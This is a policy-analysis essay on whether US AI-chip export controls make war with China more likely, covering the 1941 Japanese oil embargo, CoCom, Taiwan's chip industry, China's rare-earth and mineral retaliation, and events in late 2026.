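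The embargo put a time limit on an expansion that Japan had already begun. Japan had relied on the United States for about four fifths of its oil. At the end of July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that stocks would last two years, or 18 months in a war. In September Nagano warned other leaders that Japan still had a chance of winning but would lose that chance as time passed. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said that within two years the armed forces would have no oil, and that Japan would become a third-class nation if it did nothing.

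This is very close to Fearon's reasoning, and it helps explain why Japan attacked a country with a much larger economy even though many Japanese leaders thought they would probably lose. In the worked example, a state with only a 25 per cent chance of winning still values war at 1.5, but peace is worth at most 1 if that chance will soon fall to zero because its ships have no fuel.

Besides the loss of oil, Japan had another reason for haste, which restoring the supply would not have removed. In 1940 the US Congress had approved a huge expansion of the American navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

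Historians and political scientists also disagree about what the United States intended and expected from the embargo. The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* presents the Japanese attack as a result the United States neither intended nor expected. Some historians think Roosevelt wanted only a partial freeze and that officials turned it into a complete one. Copeland believes Roosevelt kept the sanctions knowing they would draw Japan southwards. Copeland argues that Japan would have used renewed oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was already struggling against Germany.

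If Copeland is right, lifting the embargo would have changed Japan's target rather than brought peace. The Japanese army dropped its plan to attack the Soviet Union that year in early August 1941, soon after the oil stopped, which gives this view some support. Shea objects that if leaders act on expected losses of trade, Japan should have attacked before the embargo. Copeland replies that governments try diplomacy first, and that Japan tried three times in 1941 to have the sanctions relaxed before choosing war in late November. Researchers also disagree about when the trade began to suffer. Lehmann (2009) rejects the claim that the conflict had little effect on US-Japanese trade before 1941.

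Japan could also have agreed to withdraw from China, as the United States wanted. According to ThePrint, the historian Edward Miller thinks Japan felt it had no option but to strike, yet Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, wanted to end the war in China and break with Germany. Fordham suggests that years of political assassinations had helped leave decisions to men who would not compromise. Because they refused to withdraw, the embargo left them to choose between war and decline.

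Japan's case is good evidence that losing a vital import can affect when and whom a government attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can turn a peaceful government into an aggressor, because Japan had already been fighting in China for four years.

### Why did the Cold War controls not lead to war?

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994. A related body, ChinCom, covered China. The restricted goods included computers, telecommunications systems and advanced machine tools. None of the dangerous crises of the Cold War, such as those over Berlin and Cuba, began because of these controls.

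CoCom probably slowed Soviet military technology somewhat. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing CoCom with today's restrictions on China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Pentagon. Mountain thought that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet Union's inefficient economy also held back its technology, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead CoCom caused.

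Stealing the technology was easier for Soviet leaders than going to war. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB officers were working on this worldwide. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

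The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state company also sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members asked for thousands of exceptions to the controls a year. Each leak weakened the controls but also gave Soviet leaders less reason to fear a sudden decline. Smuggled and rented AI chips may be reducing the risk of war with China in the same way.

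CoCom is still only partly reassuring. The Soviet Union had its own oil and traded little with the West. In terms of Copeland's example, its economy stayed near 100 and never rose to 110, so it could not suddenly fall to 85. The two sides also had nuclear weapons for almost the whole period. Both Fearon's and Copeland's theories would lead us to expect no war under these conditions, so the absence of one does not refute either theory.

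China is more exposed, because it trades heavily with the countries that restrict it. Controls also tend to grow. American officials in the Cold War began with narrow lists but extended them, partly because civilian technology had military uses and partly to punish Soviet behaviour. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds the same pressures today, despite the Biden administration's promise to protect only a "small yard" of technologies with a "high fence". If leaders act on what they expect, as Copeland thinks, each extension could matter beyond the goods it covers, because Chinese officials may conclude that machine parts, medicines or ordinary chips could come next.

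### How are chips different from oil?

Using an AI chip doesn't consume it the way burning oil does, so a country cut off from new chips can keep using those it has. Without new oil, Japan expected its stocks to run out in two years. If China could get no more foreign AI chips and a tenth of its existing ones failed each year, four fifths would still work after two years. Even with only Chinese memory, Huawei could also add chips equal to about a quarter of the country's end-2025 total each year.

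China's relative position could still worsen quickly. The world's AI computing power would grow roughly sixfold in two years at its recent rate. If China's supply grew only by what Huawei could add, China's share would fall to about a quarter of its previous level. A complete cut-off would therefore be more serious than the current restrictions. But a smaller share would not stop China's existing weapons from working, whereas a lack of oil would have stopped Japan's ships and aircraft.

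War could also bring Japan more oil. Japanese forces captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies in early 1942 and soon had many of them producing again. An army that captured an advanced chip factory would gain much less, because the factory needs foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers to keep running. This matters most for Taiwan. An attack on American data centres might reduce the American lead, but it would not give China any chips.

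Japan tried repeatedly in 1941 to get its supply of American oil restored, whereas in 2026 the Chinese government held back H200 chips that the United States was willing to license. It accepted a short-term shortage to become less dependent later. That response fits Copeland's idea that leaders worry about future trade, but it is peaceful. It would also make little sense if Chinese leaders thought that a few years without the best chips would ruin their military position.

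Chinese leaders' view could change if AI became more important in war or the restrictions tightened sharply. One warning sign would be Chinese officials urgently trying to buy foreign chips again. A more serious one would be evidence that they were discussing a date after which China could no longer win a war, as Japanese leaders did for Japan in autumn 1941.

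## Do chip restrictions make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

Taiwan makes about 60 per cent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023). A war that stopped its factories would hurt nearly every country, including China. The "silicon shield" is the idea that this dependence deters an attack on the island. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan is still counting on its technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, to deter China.

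American restrictions have reduced what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. Until 2020 TSMC made Huawei's best chips, and until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best. China would now lose some licensed, smuggled and rented AI chips, while American AI companies would lose nearly all of their new supply.

### Does China now have less to lose?

Ben Thompson's 2025 Stratechery essay, *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, makes the fullest case that the restrictions increase the danger. Thompson, a technology analyst, argues that Chinese leaders had a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone while Chinese companies needed TSMC. The bans, he says, led those companies to manage with Chinese factories and more efficient models, just as American AI came to depend completely on Taiwan. Thompson would let Huawei use TSMC again and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best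 chips, so that an attack would again seriously harm China.

Thompson also worries about preventive war. China's military position around Taiwan has been improving, which gives its leaders a reason to wait, but an American lead in military AI could make them prefer to act sooner.

But AI chips are only a small part of what China buys. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, written after the 2022 controls, put China's chip imports from all countries at more than $400 billion. China spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 before the April 2025 ban, less than 5 per cent of that total. A war over Taiwan would also interrupt the trade in ordinary chips for phones, cars and factories, which the restrictions mostly don't cover. The restrictions have therefore weakened the shield mainly for AI.

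China's reliance on Taiwan's chip industry may weaken further. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) that Chinese regulators are considering banning Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories to make their advanced chips. Taiwan's government has considered its own limits on AI chip sales to China, although *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that its leaders are uneasy about restricting such a valuable industry.

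### Could restrictions keep China dependent?

Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, also thinks that dependence can restrain China, but he concludes that the United States should tighten its restrictions. He argues in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that Xi would attack Taiwan only if he believed China could manage the consequences. If China made all its own chips, Xi would not have to worry that an attack would cut off its supply.

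Pottinger therefore mainly wants to stop China from building a dominant chip industry, and cares less about stopping it from buying chips. He compares this to letting China buy oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. He proposed restricting the machines that make older chips as well as those that make advanced ones, and perhaps also the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. NAURA, the largest of these toolmakers, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers.

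Thompson wants tighter restrictions on equipment too, so the two differ mainly over advanced AI chips. Since January 2026, American policy has moved closer to what Thompson wants, because the government will license H200 sales but still restricts equipment. This has created little new Chinese dependence on American chips, because China's government doesn't want to import the H200s and has held back most of them.

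Dependence deters an attack only if China expects to keep its chip supply in peacetime and lose it in a war. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that broad controls weaken this deterrent by forcing China to find replacements before any war begins. They prefer narrower controls but acknowledge that their argument assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. If that risk is concentrated in the next few years, a temporary technological lead could be worth more than keeping China dependent.

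### How much do chips matter beside sovereignty?

Chinese leaders claimed Taiwan long before it made advanced chips. McCallion (2022) wrote *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. The paper argues that the chip industry is neither a strong reason for China to invade nor a strong deterrent. If economic losses could deter Chinese leaders, they would probably wait until China could make its own chips. Losing chips would not stop them if they were willing to fight a war with the United States that could reduce China's economic output by a quarter or more.

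McCallion expects China's leaders to use force mainly if Taiwan moves towards independence or they lose hope of peaceful unification. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 names both conditions.

This argument is incomplete, because if Chinese leaders are close to undecided, even a small change in the costs of war could matter. But the change is probably small. If a war would cost China 30 per cent of a year's output, and one percentage point of that came from losing AI chips, removing this loss would lower the total only to 29 per cent. Pottinger himself thinks chips are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade, and doubts that Chinese leaders fear the silicon shield at all.

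### Would China invade to seize the factories?

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two behind. But captured factories would probably produce very little. TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's machines, which need German light sources and optics. TSMC also relies on American design software, Japanese chemicals, and daily upgrades and engineering help from foreign suppliers. McCallion cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

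Even factories that were not bombed might not work. A sudden shutdown can damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace, and Taiwanese engineers might flee or refuse to cooperate. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

Collins and Erickson describe a more troubling possibility: China takes over TSMC without invading. In their hypothetical 2027 case, the Chinese military holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships stop for inspection at Chinese ports. Xi promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments will be safe. After TSMC's share price collapses, Chinese state companies offer to buy 51 per cent of the company in return for an end to the pressure.

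The factories would still be working in this case, so the United States and its allies would have to decide whether to stop supplying them. Cutting off supplies would also cut off the chips that American companies need, and Collins and Erickson think some governments would refuse to do it. But they consider the whole scenario improbable. Taiwan's government could take a special share with a veto over any sale, American authorities could try to invalidate a forced purchase, and TSMC's staff could quietly sabotage production.

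### Would China attack to deny chips to the United States?

If Chinese leaders wanted to slow American AI, they would not need to keep Taiwan's chip factories working. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that restrictions could make shutting the factories down more tempting. If both countries bought freely from Taiwan, a shutdown would hurt both. Now that the United States gets most of the chips and China makes some of its own, it would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Bresnick gives this warning despite supporting strict chip controls.

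China's gain would come slowly, because a stoppage at Taiwan's factories would not remove the chips already in American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the United States had roughly 17 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and China about 2 million. If Taiwan's factories stood idle throughout 2026 while Huawei still made its 880,000, the American lead would fall from about 8.5 times to about six. If the factories kept running and 78 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States, the American total would roughly double.

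A year's stoppage would therefore roughly halve the computing power the United States would otherwise have had, but leave it well ahead of China. A longer stoppage would help China more. An industry study that McCallion cites estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years, during which Huawei could expand. Expecting Huawei to expand assumes the war would spare China's factories and their supplies of foreign parts, which is optimistic.

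Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain the main influence on Chinese leaders. They think denial would become a serious motive only if those leaders believed China was falling irrevocably behind in AI. Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, so they had little reason to believe this.

### Could China use a blockade instead?

China could stop Taiwan's chip production without landing troops, because the island imports most of its energy. The think tank CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade. If China also attacked the electricity grid, power production might fall to 20 per cent of its earlier level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). At that level, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking.

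A blockade would be very risky for China. *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham's 2025 account of the war games, concludes that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large war. In *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen expect Chinese leaders to prefer a slower campaign of economic, legal and cyber pressure to limit Taiwan's fuel supply.

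The silicon shield offers little protection against such a campaign. Chinese forces could put pressure on the rest of Taiwan's economy while letting fuel reach the chip factories and finished chips leave, as they do in Collins and Erickson's scenario. China would keep its own supply of chips and give other countries less reason to intervene. Selling China more AI chips would do little to deter this kind of coercion.

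### What is known about Chinese intentions?

None of the available evidence isolates the effect of chip restrictions on the risk of an attack. In the most often cited Chinese statement, from June 2022, a prominent economist said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". This links economic pressure to an attack on Taiwan, but the economist was talking about much wider sanctions and did not set government policy. In a 2021 video, a Chinese commentator listed the chance to nationalise TSMC among ten benefits of taking Taiwan. Both statements came before the October 2022 chip rules, although Huawei had already lost access to TSMC.

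Xi has spoken about Taiwan mainly in political terms. When he met Trump in May 2026, state media reported that he warned of conflict if the United States mishandled "the Taiwan question", which he called the most important issue between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's plans to stop using Taiwanese factories show that Xi isn't trying to capture them. The plans are reasonable evidence of that, but they are weaker evidence about the overall risk of war, because a government that wanted to be ready for a war over Taiwan would also try to reduce its dependence on the island.

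In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It expected them to consider the readiness of their forces, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. The Office did not name chips among these factors, but the list is not meant to be complete. It also reported that Chinese leaders suspect the United States of using Taiwan to hold back China's rise, and chip restrictions could plausibly add to that suspicion.

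Other American officials have sounded more worried. In late 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). This is compatible with the intelligence agencies' view, since a government can prepare for a war without planning to start it. After the May summit, some of Trump's advisers feared that Xi might move against Taiwan within five years, before the United States had secured its chip supply, as Kapper (2026) reports in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*

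In a CSIS survey that Lin, Hart and colleagues published in January 2024, specialists outside government mostly thought China was more likely to impose a blockade or a more limited quarantine on Taiwan than to invade it in the next five years. Axios' *China is unable to invade Taiwan, most U.S. and Taiwanese experts say* (2024) reported that only 26 per cent of the 52 American experts and 17 per cent of the 35 Taiwanese experts agreed that China could carry out an effective amphibious invasion in that time. These are opinions about what China can and will do, so they cannot show how a change in chip policy would affect its decisions.

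Public opinion may not push Chinese leaders towards war either. Pham and Scholten describe unification by force as popular in mainland China, but The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, based on surveys from July 2025 to January 2026, finds no public mandate for an invasion.

Researchers could look for changes in Chinese military activity after each new chip rule, but other events would make the results hard to interpret. In August 2022, two months before the first AI chip restrictions, China held large military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. A comparison that began in October would miss this political cause of the tension.

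Chip restrictions have probably had only a small effect on the risk of an attack so far. They slightly reduce what China would lose in a war and give it some reason to deny chips to the United States. They may also slow China's military and keep it dependent on foreign equipment. It is unclear which of these effects matters more, but all of them seem minor compared with Taiwan's status and the chance that the United States would intervene.

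### Would more factories in Arizona reduce the danger?

TSMC opened an advanced plant in Arizona in late 2024 and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there. As of August 2025, its chips still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States would gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but shortages of workers and water may slow construction.

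Once American companies can get enough chips elsewhere, China will gain less by stopping Taiwan's factories. But moving production takes years, and Chinese leaders who wanted to deny chips to the United States would have a reason to act before the new plants were ready. Announcing the move could therefore briefly increase the danger it is meant to remove.

New plants would not restore China's reasons to protect Taiwan's factories, and those reasons are Thompson's main concern. But new plants could make Pottinger's threat more credible, because the United States and its allies could cut off a captured TSMC without losing all of their own supply. Pottinger recommends that TSMC spread its production for a similar reason. Spreading production would also weaken the hold over American industry that Collins and Erickson fear China would gain from a forced takeover.

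The main risk is that the United States might become less willing to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten therefore favour some TSMC plants abroad but oppose copying the whole supply chain inside the United States. Many Taiwanese share the concern. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that American pressure to move production has reduced their trust in the United States, but that heavy investment by Taiwanese companies could also tie the two countries more closely.

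McCallion thinks new factories are useful because they give the United States time to secure its chips without fighting for them. The factories would not change China's claim to Taiwan.

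## How has China retaliated?

The Chinese government has responded to American chip rules with trade measures, mainly limits on minerals that Western factories need. Its most damaging step, the rare-earth controls of April 2025, was a response to tariffs. None of the chip rules has clearly led to a military response.

The table lists China's main steps since 2023. Chinese officials often don't name the measure they are responding to, so the second column is inferred partly from timing.

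| Date | What came before | What China did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US chip rules of October 2022 | Barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips | By October 2025 Micron reportedly planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China |
| August 2023 | New Dutch limits on chipmaking machines | Required licences for gallium and germanium | Exports of both fell to zero that month |
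| December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, a day earlier | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Small for gallium and germanium, which had already stopped reaching the US |
| April 2025 | US tariffs, two days earlier | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before |
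| October 2025 | US extension of its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Required licences for more rare earths and for foreign goods containing them | Little, because China suspended the controls within weeks |
| August 2026 | US limits on Chinese telecoms and other equipment, and Xinjiang sanctions | Tightened drone exports and penalised six US entities | No figures yet |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access | Threatened countermeasures | None announced by early December |

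### Minerals as an answer to chip rules

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its limits on chipmaking machines, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Both metals go into radar, infrared sensors and some chips, and China refines most of the world's supply of both. Exports stopped in August while companies waited for approval, then resumed to many buyers. By the end of 2024, germanium cost roughly twice as much outside China as it had before the licences. The ministry also announced licences for graphite in October 2023, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules.

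The December 2024 ban was more openly a reprisal. Its second clause barred, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with possible military uses, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) calls the ban "largely symbolic" because China had already restricted gallium and germanium. Chinese customs data support this assessment, showing no shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024.

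China did not require licences for antimony until that September. The price of antimony more than tripled during 2024, although it was already rising before the licence requirement. After the ban, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply. Some of these imports were probably Chinese material sent through third countries, a route also used to evade chip restrictions.

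Chinese regulators have also opened antitrust investigations into American chip companies, including Nvidia a week after the December 2024 rule and Qualcomm in October 2025. Bradford and colleagues think officials choose such targets partly because investigating them does little harm at home, since Nvidia could no longer sell many of its advanced chips in China. The White House said after the truce of late 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

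### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which make magnets strong and heat-resistant enough for electric motors, jet engines and missiles. Foreign factories ran short within weeks of the new requirement, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for several days in May. The United States received only 46 tonnes of Chinese magnets that month.

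China was responding to President Trump's tariffs of 2 April, not to the American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which came later that month. But in July 2025 the US government reversed the H20 restriction, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets. Chinese officials had therefore used a response to tariffs to win a concession on chips, which gives them a reason to restrict mineral exports again when chip rules tighten.

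China's controls of October 2025 are better evidence for critics of the restrictions, because two export-control measures brought the United States and China close to a much wider trade war in under two weeks. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later the Chinese government added more rare earths to its export-control list, along with controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology. It also planned to require licences for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This plan closely resembled the American rules that cover chips made in Taiwan. Trump then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

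Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and both governments suspended their newest export controls for a year. China's licence requirement for foreign-made goods therefore did not take effect in December as planned.

### How much supply did the truce restore?

*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, under which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended the truce until 10 January 2027.

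American buyers have recovered only part of the supply they lost. According to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), they received 512 tonnes of Chinese magnets in August 2026, eleven times as much as in May 2025 but 13 per cent less than in August 2025. A single month is weak evidence, because shipments vary a good deal. But a general shortage is unlikely to explain the low sales to the United States, because Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that China's magnet exports worldwide reached record levels in the first half of the year.

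Prices have risen too. China earned 61.1 per cent more from exports of rare-earth ore and metals in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the quantity exported fell by 6.4 per cent, according to ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 72 per cent (1.611 ÷ 0.936 = 1.72). Stronger demand or a shift towards more expensive metals, rather than the controls, may explain some of this increase.

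In 2026 Japan lost more from Chinese export restrictions over Taiwan than the United States lost from China's response to any chip rule. China restricted exports to the country in January after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China's magnet exports to Japan were 52.2 per cent lower in July than a year earlier and 17.1 per cent lower in August, when exports of unwrought tungsten fell by 94.7 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

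### The Chinese government's case

Chinese officials say the United States has stretched the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce, and that the real aim of the chip rules is to hold back China's development. They also call the rules "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that American law reaches dealings between Chinese companies and companies in other countries. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made all three complaints about the November rule, accusing the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries".

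The complaint about jurisdiction accurately describes the American rules, which cover chips made in Taiwan and rented out in Malaysia. But the Chinese government weakened its argument when it claimed similar powers over foreign goods in October 2025. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) defends China's mineral controls as a way to safeguard national security and prevent instability. This is close to the American argument for restricting chips.

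Statements by American officials give some support to the charge of containment. In September 2022, weeks before the first AI chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Supporters of the restrictions can answer that military-civil fusion makes some commercial harm unavoidable. Chinese leaders may still see the restrictions as an attempt to keep their country behind, and they will respond according to what they believe the purpose is.

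### What happened in November 2026?

The US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

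Governments in South-East Asia, where much of the affected business takes place, reacted cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with the US rules, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports, even though the country has attracted almost $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

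The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour-long meeting in which both leaders still said relations should stay stable. The Chinese account of the talks did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

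China then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the December 2024 metals ban was due to end on 27 November, so officials could have restored the ban by doing nothing. On 24 November, eight days after the American announcement, they extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. They had already extended the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) dates that decision to 9 November, before the new chip rule, so that extension is not evidence of their reaction to the rule.

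By early December, China appeared to have announced no countermeasure against the rule. When asked about chips on 3 December, the Foreign Ministry said only that its position was consistent (Beijing News, 2026). The halt in Nvidia's licensed shipments could be an informal response, but Chinese officials had been limiting those imports for months.

China does not show this restraint in every dispute. When the US Commerce Department moved to close chip "loopholes" in June 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce protested but announced no measures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). In August, the ministry tightened controls on drone exports and barred six US entities from doing business in China. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) attributes these steps to restrictions by the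 American telecoms regulator and sanctions over Xinjiang. Chinese officials may react less to chip rules because those rules also help them persuade companies to buy Chinese chips.

The threat of retaliation remains because the truce is extended only for short periods. Unless officials renew it, China's rare-earth controls return on 10 January and its metals ban on 27 January. A former Chinese official told Reuters, in AsiaOne's account of the summit, that China now keeps its promises "step by step" rather than all at once. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December and may extend the truce then.

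### Has a chip rule led to a military step?

The Chinese government has repeatedly cut off military talks to show displeasure, so they are a useful test of how it responded to US chip rules. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled talks between commanders, defence officials and naval officers. It took no similar step after the chip rules of October 2022, although there was little left to cancel. Less than a month after the next major chip rule, in October 2023, Xi and Biden agreed to restore the talks.

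Military contacts broke down again in November 2024, when China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Chinese officials blamed American support for Taiwan.

The closest match in time between a chip rule and a Chinese military operation came in December 2024. About a week after the United States expanded its controls, Taiwan reported nearly 90 Chinese naval and coastguard ships in the region. But Taiwan's president had just travelled through Hawaii and Guam, and China had responded to similar trips with exercises before. Events a year later gave critics of the controls even less support. Trump announced in early December 2025 that he would let China buy H200 chips, but the Chinese military still held large exercises around Taiwan at the end of the month, after a big American arms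 sale to the island.

The military talks continued in November 2026. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, starting two days after the chip rule was announced, to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). China had cancelled the same naval talks over Pelosi's visit. Earlier in November, the two sides had also discussed how to avoid miscalculation in a crisis, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

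The public record suggests that China took the military steps because of Taiwan, not chips. But chip restrictions could have influenced secret war planning or a decision to build more missiles, and neither would appear in the public record.

### Can retaliation weaken Western armies?

The truce does little for American arms makers. The Chinese government extended its suspension in November 2026 but left the first clause of the December 2024 notice in force. That clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes.

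Western weapons need small but important amounts of these materials. Radars use gallium, thermal sights use germanium, and ammunition primers use antimony. Missiles and fighter aircraft need heat-resistant magnets made with samarium. Aircraft makers also rely on Chinese yttrium for engine alloys and protective coatings, according to *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026). Even the buyers have trouble tracing the supply chains. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a month after finding a Chinese alloy in one of their magnets.

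Retaliation could therefore undo some of the military benefit of restricting chips. Suppose restrictions slow the Chinese military's software a little, but a magnet shortage also slows American missile production. The United States might then be less able to replace its losses in a war over Taiwan, and Chinese leaders might be more confident of outlasting it. Public evidence on lost weapons production is too limited to tell which effect is larger.

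China cannot enforce such a ban perfectly. A kilogram of germanium is at least as easy to reroute as a chip, and a government can stockpile the modest amounts its weapons need. Supporters of chip restrictions can also argue that China would cut off these minerals in a war anyway, and that an earlier shortage at least prompts Western governments to find other suppliers. The US government has been paying for new mines and magnet factories. This argument is reasonable if the new supplies are available before a war starts. Until then, each round of retaliation uses up stocks and raises the cost of rearming.

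### Do domestic politics hold both governments back?

Bradford and colleagues argue that domestic pressures in the United States and China slow the escalation of the technology dispute. American chip companies earn money in China and lobby against restrictions that would cost them sales. The Chinese government depends on economic growth for part of its legitimacy, so it avoids reprisals that would damage its own industries. Bradford and colleagues expect a long contest without a lasting settlement or uncontrolled escalation.

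Bradford and colleagues wrote before most of the events of 2025, when China retaliated much more heavily than their account suggests. It could do so because the government owns the country's rare earth deposits and controls a few large producers, which lets officials restrict exports quickly and with little harm to China compared with the harm to foreign factories. Bradford and colleagues recognise this power but treat China's earlier mineral measures mainly as "warning shots". The speed of the settlement in October 2025 fits their theory better than the retaliation does, though fear of what the other side could do would also explain it.

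The restraint in the United States may be weakening. Lobbying works best when companies have Chinese sales to protect, and in November 2026 Nvidia was shipping no approved AI chips to China. The Trump administration also took its tougher line soon after Jensen Huang, a Trump ally, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (he later returned). The timing is evidence that his influence mattered, but not proof. Bradford and colleagues point out that presidents can tighten export controls without a new vote in Congress, and that both parties favour looking tough on China.

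Their optimism is mainly about trade policy. They contrast it with more alarming forecasts, including Graham Allison's view that a military conflict was "more likely than not". But companies that can talk a president out of a chip rule may have little influence in a naval confrontation near Taiwan. And a Chinese government that avoids costly sanctions to protect growth might accept far greater losses over sovereignty.

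## Does the danger grow if AI could decide who dominates?

China has answered the chip rules with trade measures, which is consistent with the rules' modest effect on its military power. Both governments would have reason to take bigger risks if they expected AI to produce a decisive advantage, a lead so large that whoever held it could impose their will on every rival. Most writers who expect such an advantage are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

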